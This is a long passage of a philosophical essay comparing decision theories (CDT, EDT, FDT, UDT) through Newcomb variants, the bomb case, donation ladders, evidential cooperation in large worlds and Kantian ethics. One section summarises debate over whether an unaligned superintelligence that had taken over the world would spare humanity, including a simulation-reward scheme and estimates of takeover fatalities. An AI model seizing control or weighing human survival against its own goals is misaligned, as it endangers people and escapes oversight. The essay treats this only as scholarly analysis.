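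Suppose Ann sees the million. Under CDT and EDT she takes both boxes, which guarantees her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the most common view. Under FDT she leaves the thousand, because she is choosing what her decision procedure outputs for the input "the large box is full". If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, "leave the thousand" is worth about $990,010 and "take both" about $11,000. The second figure is so low because, when she imagines her procedure returning "take both", she also imagines that the large box would probably be empty.

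This is the hitchhiker's problem with the same sums of money. The driver rescues Ann if she would give up $1,000 after reaching the city, and the predictor fills the box if she would give up $1,000 after seeing it full. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told deserve little trust. That could count against either intuition. Someone who takes both boxes could say that Ann should pay the driver only because she owes him the money.

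Drescher argues for leaving the thousand with an odder case. In a deterministic universe, the state of the world a billion years ago settles whether he raises his right hand now. If he wants that past state to have been one that leads to a raised hand, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change or cause anything in the past. But it would be a mistake to keep his hand down because the past is fixed, since in such a universe the future is fixed too and people still have reasons to choose. He applies the same reasoning to Ann. He grants that the large box is full and that nothing can now empty it, but says that if she were to take both boxes, the world must have been in a state from which the predictor could foresee this, and the large box would be empty.

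The comparison is imperfect. Drescher doesn't already know what the past was like when he raises his hand, while Ann can see what the predictor did. There is also no possible case in which Drescher raises his hand and the past state was of the other kind, but if the predictor is fallible, Ann can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, as a few people do. Drescher admits that the advice is too counterintuitive to defend fully in a short talk, and that the argument needs a theory of what "would be" the case if someone acted differently. He still extends the argument to people, and thinks Ann may have reason to cooperate even when she already knows that others have cooperated with her.

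Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to this use of "would". In ordinary English, if Ann took both boxes in front of her, she would get what is in them. FDT instead has her assess an act mostly by considering situations where she doesn't perform it, since she can't take a million from a box she imagines is empty. Schwarz thinks FDT's defenders should say openly that they are asking a different question, about what would be true if FDT gave different advice, and then argue that a rational agent ought to care about the answer.

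A discussion below his post produced a version with smaller sums. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that, before paying, she had worked out that under FDT he should return it, and that this amused her so much that she paid him in full, when she would otherwise have paid only $10. Under FDT Fred should return the $9, even though he already has the $20, because he ends up with $11 instead of $10. Few people will feel that he should. That may be partly because Alice owed him the $20 anyway, so this example has moral overtones too.

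### An empty box

Now suppose the large box is empty. Whether Ann should still leave the thousand depends on which of her choices the predictor tried to predict. Drescher's predictor predicted what she would do if she saw a full box. Another predictor might predict what she would do if she saw an empty one, and put in the million only if it predicts she would leave the thousand even then. The table gives the expected value of each of her four policies if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

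| Ann's policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Always take only the large box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Leave the thousand only if the large box is full | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Leave the thousand only if the large box is empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |

If the predictor predicted what Ann would do on seeing a full box, what she does on seeing an empty one has no effect on the forecast, so under all the theories she may as well take the thousand. If it predicted what she would do on seeing an empty box, the best policy is to leave the thousand when the large box is empty and take everything when it is full. If she follows this policy, the predictor will misjudge her one time in a hundred, and she will then see an empty box, leave the $1,000, and get nothing.

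Leaving the $1,000 is harder to accept when the other box is empty than when it holds a million. If Ann sees a full box, she gives up a little of what her policy brought her, but if she sees an empty one, she gives up $1,000 for the sake of a million she knows she won't get. This is much like paying Omega after the coin has landed tails, except that her loss is due to the predictor's mistake rather than the coin.

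In describing the problem, Schwarz says only that a demon predicts whether people will take one box. He then says that agents do better under CDT whether the large box is full or empty. Under the rule used in Drescher and in Yudkowsky and Soares, they do better under CDT only when the large box is full, because FDT and CDT both recommend taking the thousand when it is empty.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

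William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes such a choice with extreme stakes. Ann must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box. If it had predicted that she would take the left-hand box, it would not have put a bomb there. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. Ann is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

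Under CDT and EDT, Ann should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take the bomb, because if her procedure returned "left", the predictor's simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff.

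A commenter on the essay noted that it doesn't specify what the simulated Ann saw. If she saw no bomb, she naturally took the left-hand box. A real Ann who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and under UDT she pays the $100 like everyone else. The objection works only if the simulated Ann also saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the case so that the predictor explicitly forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb. This is the same as the difference between forecasting what someone would do on seeing a full box and forecasting what they would do on seeing an empty one.

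In the rewritten case, suppose that burning to death is as bad for Ann as losing *D* dollars and, for simplicity, that the right-hand box still costs $100. A policy of taking the left-hand box even if it contains a bomb has an expected cost of *D* dollars divided by a trillion trillion. A policy of taking the right-hand box costs her almost exactly $100. The first policy is therefore better unless *D* is more than a hundred trillion trillion. If no sum could compensate her for even the smallest added risk of such a death, she can follow UDT and still pay the $100. But most people accept much larger risks of dying for much smaller savings, for example by driving across town to a cheaper shop.

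Guaranteed Payoffs applies at the cash machine and in front of a full box as well as in the bomb case, because Ann knows every payoff there too. Anyone who accepts the principle without exception must say that she should keep the $1,000 at the cash machine and take both boxes when she sees the full one. MacAskill accepts this conclusion about acts, though he thinks Ann ought to be the sort of person who pays the driver.

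### Agents who seldom get there

Defenders of FDT answer that an agent with the right policy almost never sees the bomb. Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that the problem's description gives the odds. An agent who would take the left-hand box saves $100 with odds of a trillion trillion to one. Demski compares complaining about the remaining case to losing a bet at those odds and then calling the bet irrational. He also thinks that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that one should judge agents by how they fare over that whole process, not from the moment they see the bomb.

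But the gambler who lost has nothing left to decide. Ann is more like a gambler who has lost but can still leave without paying, and the question is why she shouldn't. Demski has to answer that she should choose by the odds she had at the outset, which MacAskill denies. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) bases its defence on the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. A critic can grant that assumption too and still deny that it matters once Ann can see the result.

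The appeal to rarity doesn't cover every case either. In an example from *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), everyone in the world has fallen into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9 per cent accuracy simulates Ann and wakes her only if it forecasts that, thirty years later, she will cut off her own leg for no benefit. Under FDT, she should cut off the leg when the time comes. This situation isn't rare for agents like her, since nearly all of them end up in it. The essay calls the advice crazy because she is already awake.

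A defender can also say that Ann has had thirty years of life in return for the leg. The hitchhiker, who gets to the city, and the Ann who sees a full box have also had something in return. The Ann facing the bomb has had nothing, so her defender has to rely on how unlikely she was to end up there. Both replies support the policy, but a defender who appeals to rarity has to persuade her to accept a loss for a benefit she never received.

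How unlikely the situation was depends on how accurate the predictor is. Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who will ruin Ann unless she pays $1, and who seldom threatens people who would refuse. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks Ann would be insane not to pay, since avoiding blackmail is no longer one of her options. One of his readers pointed out that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. If ruin would cost Ann $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than about one refuser in 100,000 is threatened anyway. No human blackmailer judges people that well. Schwarz replied that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer is still possible, and that under FDT Ann should then accept ruin to save a dollar. He is right, but that case is as far from real life as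 the bomb case.

Other defenders suggest that Ann shouldn't be so sure the threat is real. If her policy is to refuse, the Ann who receives it may be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answers that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The suggestion is easier to take literally when the predictor runs a detailed simulation, because the simulated Ann might be conscious and unable to tell that she is simulated. But a purely selfish Ann still has no reason to take the left-hand box, because it kills her if she is real, and her choice doesn't affect what happens to her if she is simulated. She has a reason to take it only if the simulated Ann cares what happens to the real one. The usual form of UDT assumes that she does, since it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

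### Who does better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it end up with more of what they want. Schwarz doubts that this is a neutral test. If two agents face the same full box, the one that follows CDT leaves with $1,000 more than the one that follows FDT. FDT comes out ahead only if one also counts how often each agent sees a full box, and then the result depends on what predictors there are.

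Schwarz illustrates this with Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's original problem, with the large one opaque, but the demon fills it only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem. Those who would have taken both in the original leave with $1,001,000, and those who would have taken one leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because the payoff depends on what agents would do in some other problem. One of Schwarz's readers made the more practical reply that people often extend trust to those they judge trustworthy, and hardly ever reward people for being untrustworthy. That is a good reason to expect a disposition like the hitchhiker's to benefit people in ordinary life, but it makes the case for FDT depend on which dispositions the agents around them reward.

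In another of Schwarz's examples, the earlier agent makes no prediction. Suppose Ann is sure that having a child would make her miserable, though she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having one. Schwarz concludes that in this case FDT's followers have much worse lives than CDT's.

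Some readers objected that her father's choice can't have been the same as Ann's, since the argument gives him no reason to have a child. Schwarz answered that Ann only needs some reason to believe that it was the same. Another weakness of his comparison is that it counts only people who exist. If Ann's father had followed CDT, he would have remained childless, and Ann ranks never existing below being miserable. The person who does best is a follower of CDT whose father followed FDT.

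### A partner who took because it expected you to

Suppose now that Ben, who forecasts well, chooses first in the donation game, and Ann sees his choice before making hers. He took because of something he predicted about her. Under CDT and EDT, she takes too. Under UDT, her choice depends on what he was trying to predict. The table shows her average payoff if his forecasts are right nine times in ten.

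| Ann's policy | Ben gives if he expects her to repay a gift | Ben gives if he expects her to give even if he takes | Ben gives only if he expects her to give either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give if he gave, take if he took | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Always give | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Always take | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Take if he gave, give if he took | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.7 |

If Ben wanted to know whether Ann would repay a gift, he is like the driver, or like the predictor who asks about a full box. Ann's best policy is then to repay gifts and to take from anyone who has taken. Ben has taken, so she takes, and UDT agrees with CDT and EDT. If he wanted to know whether she would give even after he had taken, her best policy is to give to him now, although she would have taken from him if he had given. If he helps only people who would give either way, her best policy is to give whatever he does, so she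 gives now and would also have repaid a gift.

If Ben cares only about his own harvest, he has a reason to ask whether Ann would help him in return, because helping someone who will do so gets him 5 instead of 2. He has no such reason to reward people for helping those who don't help them. If Ann would work in his field even after he stayed at home, he could get 7 by staying at home. So when a self-interested neighbour has refused to help because he expected no help in return, policy reasoning usually gives Ann no reason to help him.

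There is one important exception. Ben may have tried to predict what Ann would do after seeing his choice, and then done the same himself. If her policy is to copy him, he could predict that she will give or that she will take, and either prediction would come true because he would act on it and she would copy him. If her policy is to give no matter what he does, only the prediction that she will give can be correct.

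Let *h* be the chance that Ben settles on the hopeful forecast when Ann's policy is to copy him. Copying him is then worth 2 + 3*h* to her. Always giving is worth 4.5 if he still misjudges her one time in ten, so it is the better policy whenever *h* is below five-sixths. Under UDT she would then give even after seeing that Ben has taken, because a policy of always giving makes him likely to give.

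If she gives, she also shows that his forecast was wrong, which should make her wonder whether he made one. Suppose that one neighbour in ten is an unconditional defector and that the other nine do whatever they forecast she will do, as this Ben does. If she always gives and the forecasts are right nine times in ten, 19 neighbours in 100 will take from her: ten unconditional defectors and nine who misjudged her. If the forecasts are right 99 times in 100, more than 90% of those who take from her will be unconditional defectors, whom no policy of hers could have influenced. So the better her neighbours are at predicting her, the more likely it is that one who takes from her is an unconditional defector.

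Under UDT this doesn't by itself change her answer, because she judges the policy over all her neighbours. If forecasts are right nine times in ten, always giving averages 4.05 and always taking averages 2.45. But if she could tell the two kinds of taker apart, she could average 4.25 by giving to those who had misjudged her and taking from those who would have taken from anyone.

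## Helping those who can never repay

The Ben with the broken leg would have helped if Ann had been the one hurt, and the driver in the desert helped before Ann had to pay. Other people could never do anything for her, because they live downstream, come after her, or are far weaker than she is. Oesterheld argues that she can have a strategic reason to help even them, because the people she helps don't have to be the ones whose choices match hers. Suppose Carl can help Ann and Ann can help Ben, but Ben can't help Ann and Ann can't help Carl. If Carl reasons much as Ann does, her helping Ben is evidence that Carl will help her.

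### A circle and a ladder

In Oesterheld's donation circle, six players stand in a ring, and each either gives 5 to the next player or takes 2, without seeing what anyone else does. If all six reason alike, they get 5 each by giving and 2 each by taking. More generally, let *d* be how much more likely the player before Ann is to give if she gives than if she takes. Under EDT, she gives if *d* is above 0.4, as in the ordinary donation game. What Ben, the next player, does with her gift doesn't affect the calculation.

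If the six play many rounds, Ann may also have a causal reason to give. Suppose each player treats the next one as the previous one last treated him, in a circular tit-for-tat. Ann's gift then comes back after passing through the five other players. If each of them passes a gift on only nine times in ten, and otherwise takes, it comes back with a probability of 0.59. Her expected return is 2.95, still more than the 2 she gave up. In a circle of ten, the probability is 0.39 and the expected return is only 1.94, so on causal grounds she should take. The evidential reason doesn't weaken as the circle grows, because it depends only on how closely Ann's choice matches that of the one player who can help her.

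In the donation ladder, a gift can't return to the giver, even indirectly. The players form a line, and each can either give 5 to the next player down or take 2. Nobody can give to the first player, and a gift from the last player reaches nobody. The players reason alike and don't know their places in the line.

Suppose there are 100 players, and Ann thinks she is equally likely to be in any place. If she gives, everyone gives, and she gets 5 unless she is first, so giving is worth 0.99 × 5, or 4.95. If she takes, everyone takes, and she gets 2. She should therefore give, although nobody she could help will ever be able to help her. Only player 1 does worse than if everyone had taken, getting 0 instead of 2. If the players' choices match less than perfectly, Ann should give when *d* is above 2/4.95, or about 0.404, which is barely higher than the threshold in the circle. Even on a ladder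 of two, where she is equally likely to be first or second, giving is worth 2.5 if the choices always match, which is still more than the 2 she gets by taking.

Oesterheld also describes a donation tree, in which each player either takes 5 or gives 2 to each of at least three players further down the list. With exactly three recipients each and a long list, players average nearly 6 if everyone gives and 5 if everyone takes. Giving is the better choice only if *d* is above about five-sixths, because the recipients gain just 6 in total while the giver forgoes 5.

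### When the players know their places

Now suppose every player on the ladder learns her number before choosing. Player 1 knows that nobody can give her anything, so she takes and gets 2 rather than 0. Player 2 foresees this and knows she will receive nothing whatever she does, so she takes too. Player 3 foresees that, and so on down the ladder, until all 100 take and get 2 each. Game theorists use similar reasoning, but working backwards from the last round, to argue for defecting throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds.

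Oesterheld sums up the lesson as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", but the players need to lack only a little knowledge. Suppose they learn only which pair they are in (places 1 and 2, places 3 and 4, and so on), and the two members of a pair always choose alike. A player in the top pair has an even chance of being second, so she can expect 2.5 by giving and 2 by taking. If the top pair gives, a player in the next pair can expect 5 by giving and 4.5 by taking. Cooperation unravels only if player 1 can tell that she is first.

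It also unravels only if the players are sure of one another's reasoning. Player 42 takes because she has worked out what 41 other people will do. If she doubts that player 41 has done the same, her own choice may again be evidence about what other players in the middle do, and she may have a reason to give. Oesterheld suggests that players with numbers like hers might do better not to think about the chain. That suggestion is little help to someone who has already thought about it, and player 1 can hardly avoid noticing that nobody is above her.

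An agent who was already updateless when the numbers came out doesn't have to avoid thinking about them. She compares policies as if she might still get any number, and assumes the other players will follow the same policy she does.

| Policy that everyone follows | Player 1 gets | Average over all places |
|---|---|---|
| Take in every place | 2 | 2.00 |
| Give in every place | 0 | 4.95 |
| Give in every place except the first | 2 | 4.92 |
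| Give in every place except the last | 0 | 4.97 |

The best policy is to give in every position except the last, where a gift would reach nobody. If the policy excused player 1 from giving, player 1 would gain 2 but player 2 would lose 5. Ann was equally likely to be either of them, so she does better on average under a policy that has player 1 give, and she gives if she turns out to be player 1. Player 2 can foresee this, so the unraveling that would begin with player 1's defection doesn't start.

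No argument of this kind works on a player 1 who updates. The group does better if she gives, but she isn't one of those who gain. Her giving may be evidence that players 2 to 99 will give too, but their gifts all go down the ladder, so she receives none of them. Before she learned her number, she had a good reason to commit to giving, but committing now would only guarantee her a loss. She has a reason to give only if she cares about player 2, or if her choice is evidence about something she cares about outside this ladder. Oesterheld accepts that, without updatelessness or an earlier commitment, she wins by taking.

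He gives a single person's life as an everyday example of a ladder. Someone who cares only about her present experiences can help her later selves, who can never repay her, and doing so may be evidence that her earlier selves were as considerate towards her. But she usually knows how they treated her from the state of her savings and her teeth. If she updates on that knowledge, her choice gives her little further evidence about what they did.

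### The strong and the weak

Differences in power can produce the same structure, because the strong can often help or harm the weak easily while the weak can do nothing in return. In Oesterheld's "Intergalactic relations", many civilizations have developed at different times and mostly conceal themselves, so none knows which is the most powerful. One of them meets a much more primitive civilization, whose diseases it could cure in an instant. The leader's advisers recommend destroying the primitive civilization and using its resources. Oesterheld argues that the leader has good reason to ignore them if the civilizations' choices are correlated strongly enough. A stronger civilization that comes across the leader's own will face the same decision, and the leader's sparing the weaker civilization is evidence that the stronger one will spare the leader's.

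Suppose that the stronger civilization values the weaker one's resources at 1 and its own survival at 50. It should then spare the weaker one if *d* times the chance that it will someday be at another's mercy is more than 2 per cent. Meeting one weaker civilization shouldn't change its estimate of that chance much. If there are 100 civilizations, and it meets one of the others at random and finds it weaker, the probability that it is the strongest rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. After 49 such meetings, the probability is 50 per cent. An updating civilization therefore has less reason for mercy as it learns how strong it is, and none of this kind once it knows that it is the strongest. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations may hide partly to keep one another from finding out.

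Writers on AI disagree about whether a superintelligent AI that took over the world, and cared nothing for human welfare, would have a reason like this to spare humanity. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that it would not. His example is an AI that wants only paperclips and cooperates when this gets it more of them. People who don't understand an AI well enough to foresee how it will treat them can't base their decision to release it on that treatment, so it has no more reason to repay them than to repay a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. He grants that the AI might spare them if most of the agents it expected to meet, weighted by their wealth, would punish it for exploiting such rocks, but he doubts that the universe is like that. He also doesn't think the AI would spare them because doing so took few resources. Yudkowsky,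 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates that an AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up less than a billionth of the energy it collected by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which the man would refuse to give.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replies that humans who succeed in building a safe AI could later simulate many worlds like this one and give ten real planets to any simulated AI that spares its humans. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would be giving up one planet for a chance of ten, which is worthwhile if that chance exceeds one in eleven. Soares had asked why simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would have some of the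 best reasons to simulate this moment in history. Even if he is right, the AI would be sparing humans because it expected a reward from someone else, which a CDT agent could do too. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover would probably kill a large fraction of humanity but that literal extinction is unlikely.

### Whom to leave out

Oesterheld thinks an agent that helps those who can't repay it can safely exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Ann loses nothing by adopting this rule. People who reason as she does will probably adopt it too, but it doesn't stop them from helping her, because she cooperates superrationally herself.

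She can't safely adopt a narrower rule. If she helps only people who can repay her, the players above her on the ladder will probably do the same, and she can't repay any of them. Oesterheld gives the example of Dennis, who wonders whether all the players might follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". That rule would suit Dennis, but the others have no reason to care about his name. A player called Dana who reasoned the same way would make the exception for Dana, and if every player made their own exception, nobody would cooperate.

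Among non-reciprocators, the limit includes a neighbour who can't repay Ann but would have reasoned as she does, and excludes an unconditional defector. Strictly applied, it also excludes people who help everyone out of simple kindness, and infants and animals, who don't reason about cooperation. They can expect help only from agents who care about them. Many cases will be borderline, because correlation is a matter of degree. Oesterheld leaves open whether, in networks more complicated than a pair, agents should favour those whose choices match theirs most closely.

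If Ann helps because her choice is evidence about what others will do for her, she has no reason to cheat the recipients, whoever they are. Only pretending to help would be evidence that others will only pretend to help her. She has as much reason to help when the recipient will never find out who helped. In ordinary exchange, by contrast, she could save effort by only pretending to help, as long as nobody noticed.

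### Cooperation across a very large universe

Player 1 would have a further reason to give if her choice were evidence about what happens elsewhere. This is the idea behind *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which Oesterheld called multiverse-wide superrationality. According to several physical theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and may be one of many. The rest probably contains agents who reason much as people do. Ann can ignore them if she cares only about her harvest, which they can't affect. But many people also care about things that happen far away, such as suffering, which distant agents can increase or reduce.

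In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. It can either raise its own utility by 1 or create a society that makes art and does science, which would do 100 times as much for distant agents with other values. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of art and misery, and could relieve the misery with little effort. If the two agents reason alike, each one's decision to help the other's cause is evidence that the other will help too.

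The recipients may be unable to repay even in principle. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares only about conscious experiences and believes that computation can't produce consciousness. The inhabitants of a universe that runs like a computer program therefore can't do anything there that he would value. But they may care about what happens in his universe, where he can promote their values with little sacrifice. Oesterheld thinks Luca should do so, because it makes other agents more likely to promote his values, including agents he can't help.

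Ann's choice doesn't have to be strong evidence about any one of these agents. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of them don't correlate with her at all, but that a billion do, and that each of the billion is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if she does. If she cooperates, she can then expect ten million more of them to cooperate. He denies that this is a bet on a tiny chance of a huge reward, because a large number will almost certainly cooperate if the agents choose mostly independently of one another.

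But some of those ten million agents share Ann's values, and when they cooperate they give up something that she cares about. Christiano's calculation takes this into account. He supposes that his wormhole game, with its cost of 1 and benefit of 2, takes place between many pairs of civilizations, so that the correlation *C* and the kindness *K* can differ from one player to the next. Write E for the average over all players. If she cooperates, the share of players who cooperate rises by E[*C*], and the benefits go to whoever they happen to be playing against. The costs fall on the players whose choices match hers. She should therefore cooperate when

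2 × E[*C*] × E[*K*] > E[*C* × *K*].

Her own game is only one of a vast number, so it hardly affects either side. If she values everyone equally, she should cooperate whenever *C* is positive on average, however small it is. Suppose instead that she cares fully about a tenth of the players and not at all about the rest. If *C* is 0.2 for the players she cares about and 0.1 for the others, the left side is 0.022 and the right side is 0.020, so she cooperates. If *C* is 0.3 for the players she cares about, the left side is 0.024 and the right side is 0.030, so she defects. Dividing every *C* by a million would not change either answer, because only the ratio between the two values of *C* matters. In this example, she cooperates if her choices match those of the players she cares about less than 2.25 times as closely as they match the others'.

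### When the agents face different choices

In the wormhole game everyone has the same two options, but agents in different worlds will usually have different options, so it is unclear which acts in one world correspond to which in another. Finnveden (2023), in *Asymmetric ECL*, suggests that the correlated choice could be the more abstract one of following a certain procedure. Each agent looks for a joint plan that everyone in it can expect to gain from, then does its own part. In his simplest unequal case, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. If each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, Bob might send $2.33, and each can then expect to gain about $0.17.

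Finnveden then imagines agents who make paperclips and agents who make staples, each valuing only their own product. A paperclip maker can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, while a staple maker can make one paperclip by giving up one staple. If there is only one of each, and each raises the other's probability of following the procedure by 10 percentage points, no deal is possible. A deal requires the product of their influences and exchange rates to be above 1, and here it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06.

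In a large universe with many makers of each kind, each maker also has to consider its influence on its own kind. If this is 20 points, the test becomes

(0.1 × 0.1 × 6) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5,

and a deal is possible. Weak influence on the other side is no longer an obstacle in itself, because influence on one's own side, which determines the cost, is weak too. The number of makers on each side cancels out, since the smaller group can accept a worse rate. As in Christiano's calculation, only the relative strength of the correlations matters.

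Finnveden also describes a case that poses a problem for Oesterheld's warning against narrow limits. Two players can each press a button that costs the presser $1 and a third player $1, and gives the other presser $3. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player can help them, but not enough for them to compensate him fully and still keep $2 each. They therefore do best to cooperate only with each other. They exclude him even though he is superrational, because they have no reason to expect anyone to exclude them in the same way. Oesterheld's warning is most convincing when the agents might easily have been in one another's places, as on a ladder where nobody knows her number.

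### How much the choices really match

Nobody has measured these correlations, and there is no accepted method for estimating them. Oesterheld is optimistic mainly because agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory, so they could reason about cooperation in the same way. He also thinks negative correlations are unlikely to be a serious problem. If Ann learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, she would normally expect slightly more of the others to cooperate. The choices in a large group also can't all be strongly opposed to one another. If Ann always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben always does the opposite of Carl, then Ann and Carl always do the same thing.

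Jim Buhler wrote *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* in 2023 and later published it with a warning that he disagreed with parts of it. In it, he argues that two agents need far more than a shared decision theory for their choices to match. They also have to process information in similar ways and to have seen similar evidence. He thinks that a person's mood, or who happens to present an argument to them, could be enough to break the match. The agents most likely to meet all these conditions have a common origin, and they probably have similar values too. Buhler compares this to animals that look and behave alike, which are usually related and only rarely evolved the resemblance separately. If he is right, most of the agents whose choices match Ann's already want what she wants, and she can't predict the values of the rest well enough to help them.

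DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, similarly objects that agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. This is more damaging than the objection that all the correlations are weak, because Christiano's and Finnveden's calculations depend only on the ratio between the two correlations. With Finnveden's exchange rates, the deal between the two kinds of maker fails if each has more than about 2.4 times as much influence on its own kind as on the other. Finnveden expects agents to have more influence on those who are more like them, but doesn't estimate how much more. The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose researchers did some of the work on ECL, says in its *Overview* of that work that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

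An agent who cares equally about everyone's welfare can ignore this objection, because losses to agents like itself matter no more to it than losses to others. The objection matters for agents who want particular things and hope that strangers will provide them. Oesterheld expects superrationality to have few implications on Earth, because there are far fewer agents and people already have better evidence about one another than their own choices. If Ann lived on a real river and wondered whether the farmers upstream would help her, she would learn much more by asking her neighbours about them than from her own decision to help the farmer downstream.

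## Kantian arguments: acting as one would have everyone act

On a view that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, Ann doesn't need to find out how the farmers upstream behave, because what she should do depends on what she could will everyone to do. Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims that they could at the same time will to be universal laws. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, including the act's purpose and the circumstances that call for it.

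Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, describes two ways a maxim can fail this test. Some maxims cannot be conceived as universal laws without contradiction, and acting on one violates a *perfect duty*, which requires or forbids a particular act. Others can be conceived as universal laws, but nobody could will them as laws without contradicting their own will. Acting on one of these violates an *imperfect duty*, which sets an aim, such as other people's happiness, without specifying what to do towards it or how much. Korsgaard takes the first kind of contradiction to be practical, meaning that the act would stop achieving its purpose if everyone did it. If everyone who needed cash falsely promised to repay it, nobody would believe such promises, so they would no longer bring in any cash.

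The argument for giving in the donation game goes roughly as follows:

1. Ann may act only on a maxim that she could will to be a universal law.
2. If she takes, her maxim is to take whenever taking leaves her with more than giving would.
3. Taking always leaves a player with more, so if everyone acted on this maxim, everyone would take, and she would get 2.
4. She could not will this, since she would get 5 if everyone gave.
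5. She therefore may not act on that maxim.
6. Her only other option is to give, so she should give.

Step 4 is less secure than it looks. Taking in order to exploit a giver fails Korsgaard's practical test, because nobody can get 7 in a world where everyone takes. But if Ben has already taken, Ann can take only to avoid ending up with nothing, and taking achieves that just as well when everyone does it. The argument must then rely on what she could will, and merely preferring 5 to 2 doesn't make it contradictory to will a world of takers. Kant's own argument is that people necessarily will the means to their ends, which sometimes include other people's help. This supports only an imperfect duty, which forbids Ann a policy of never helping anyone but doesn't require her to help Ben this morning.

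### A duty that holds whatever others do

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do to get something else they want, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. "Help Ben today if you want his help tomorrow" is hypothetical, and it no longer applies to Ann once she knows that he won't help. Kant held that moral requirements are categorical and still apply when other people don't comply. *About the Groundwork* quotes his statement that every rational being must act "as if" it were always a lawmaking member of a kingdom of ends, an ideal community whose members all make and follow the same laws. Ann can act this way without believing that she lives in such a community.

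Korsgaard connects this to a view of responsibility. Each person determines only part of what happens, and if Ann does her part properly, what Ben does with his is up to him. So getting 0 doesn't show that Ann chose wrongly.

Hofstadter's superrational players also compare only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike, but they do so because they expect to act alike. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) contrasts them with Kantian players, who make the same comparison because of an imperative. If Ann learns that Ben has taken, she loses the expectation that a superrational argument depends on, but a Kantian argument doesn't need it. The Kantian argument also doesn't depend on whether Ben would have acted differently if Ann's policy had been different, which was the crucial question under UDT. It appears to support helping even an unconditional defector, without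 assuming that Ann cares about him or that anyone will reward her.

### Korsgaard on dealing with wrongdoers

Critics of Kant often object that such a duty leaves good people at the mercy of bad ones. Their usual example is his claim that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Korsgaard argues that the formula of universal law permits this lie. The murderer wouldn't ask unless he thought the householder didn't know what he was planning. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would still expect a truthful answer, so the lie would still work. His own deception has put him "in a morally unprotected position". *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues, against Korsgaard, that the formula of universal law forbids the lie too.

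Kant's formula of humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means, is stricter than the formula of universal law. On Korsgaard's reading, it rules out any act to which the other person could not possibly consent, because the act works only if that person doesn't know about it or can't stop it. This rules out all lies. Korsgaard reconciles the two formulas by borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had separate principles for ideal conditions and for conditions in which people behave unjustly. In her view, people should live by the formula of humanity in ordinary life. When doing so would make them tools of evil, they may treat that formula as a goal to work towards, but they may never violate the formula of universal law.

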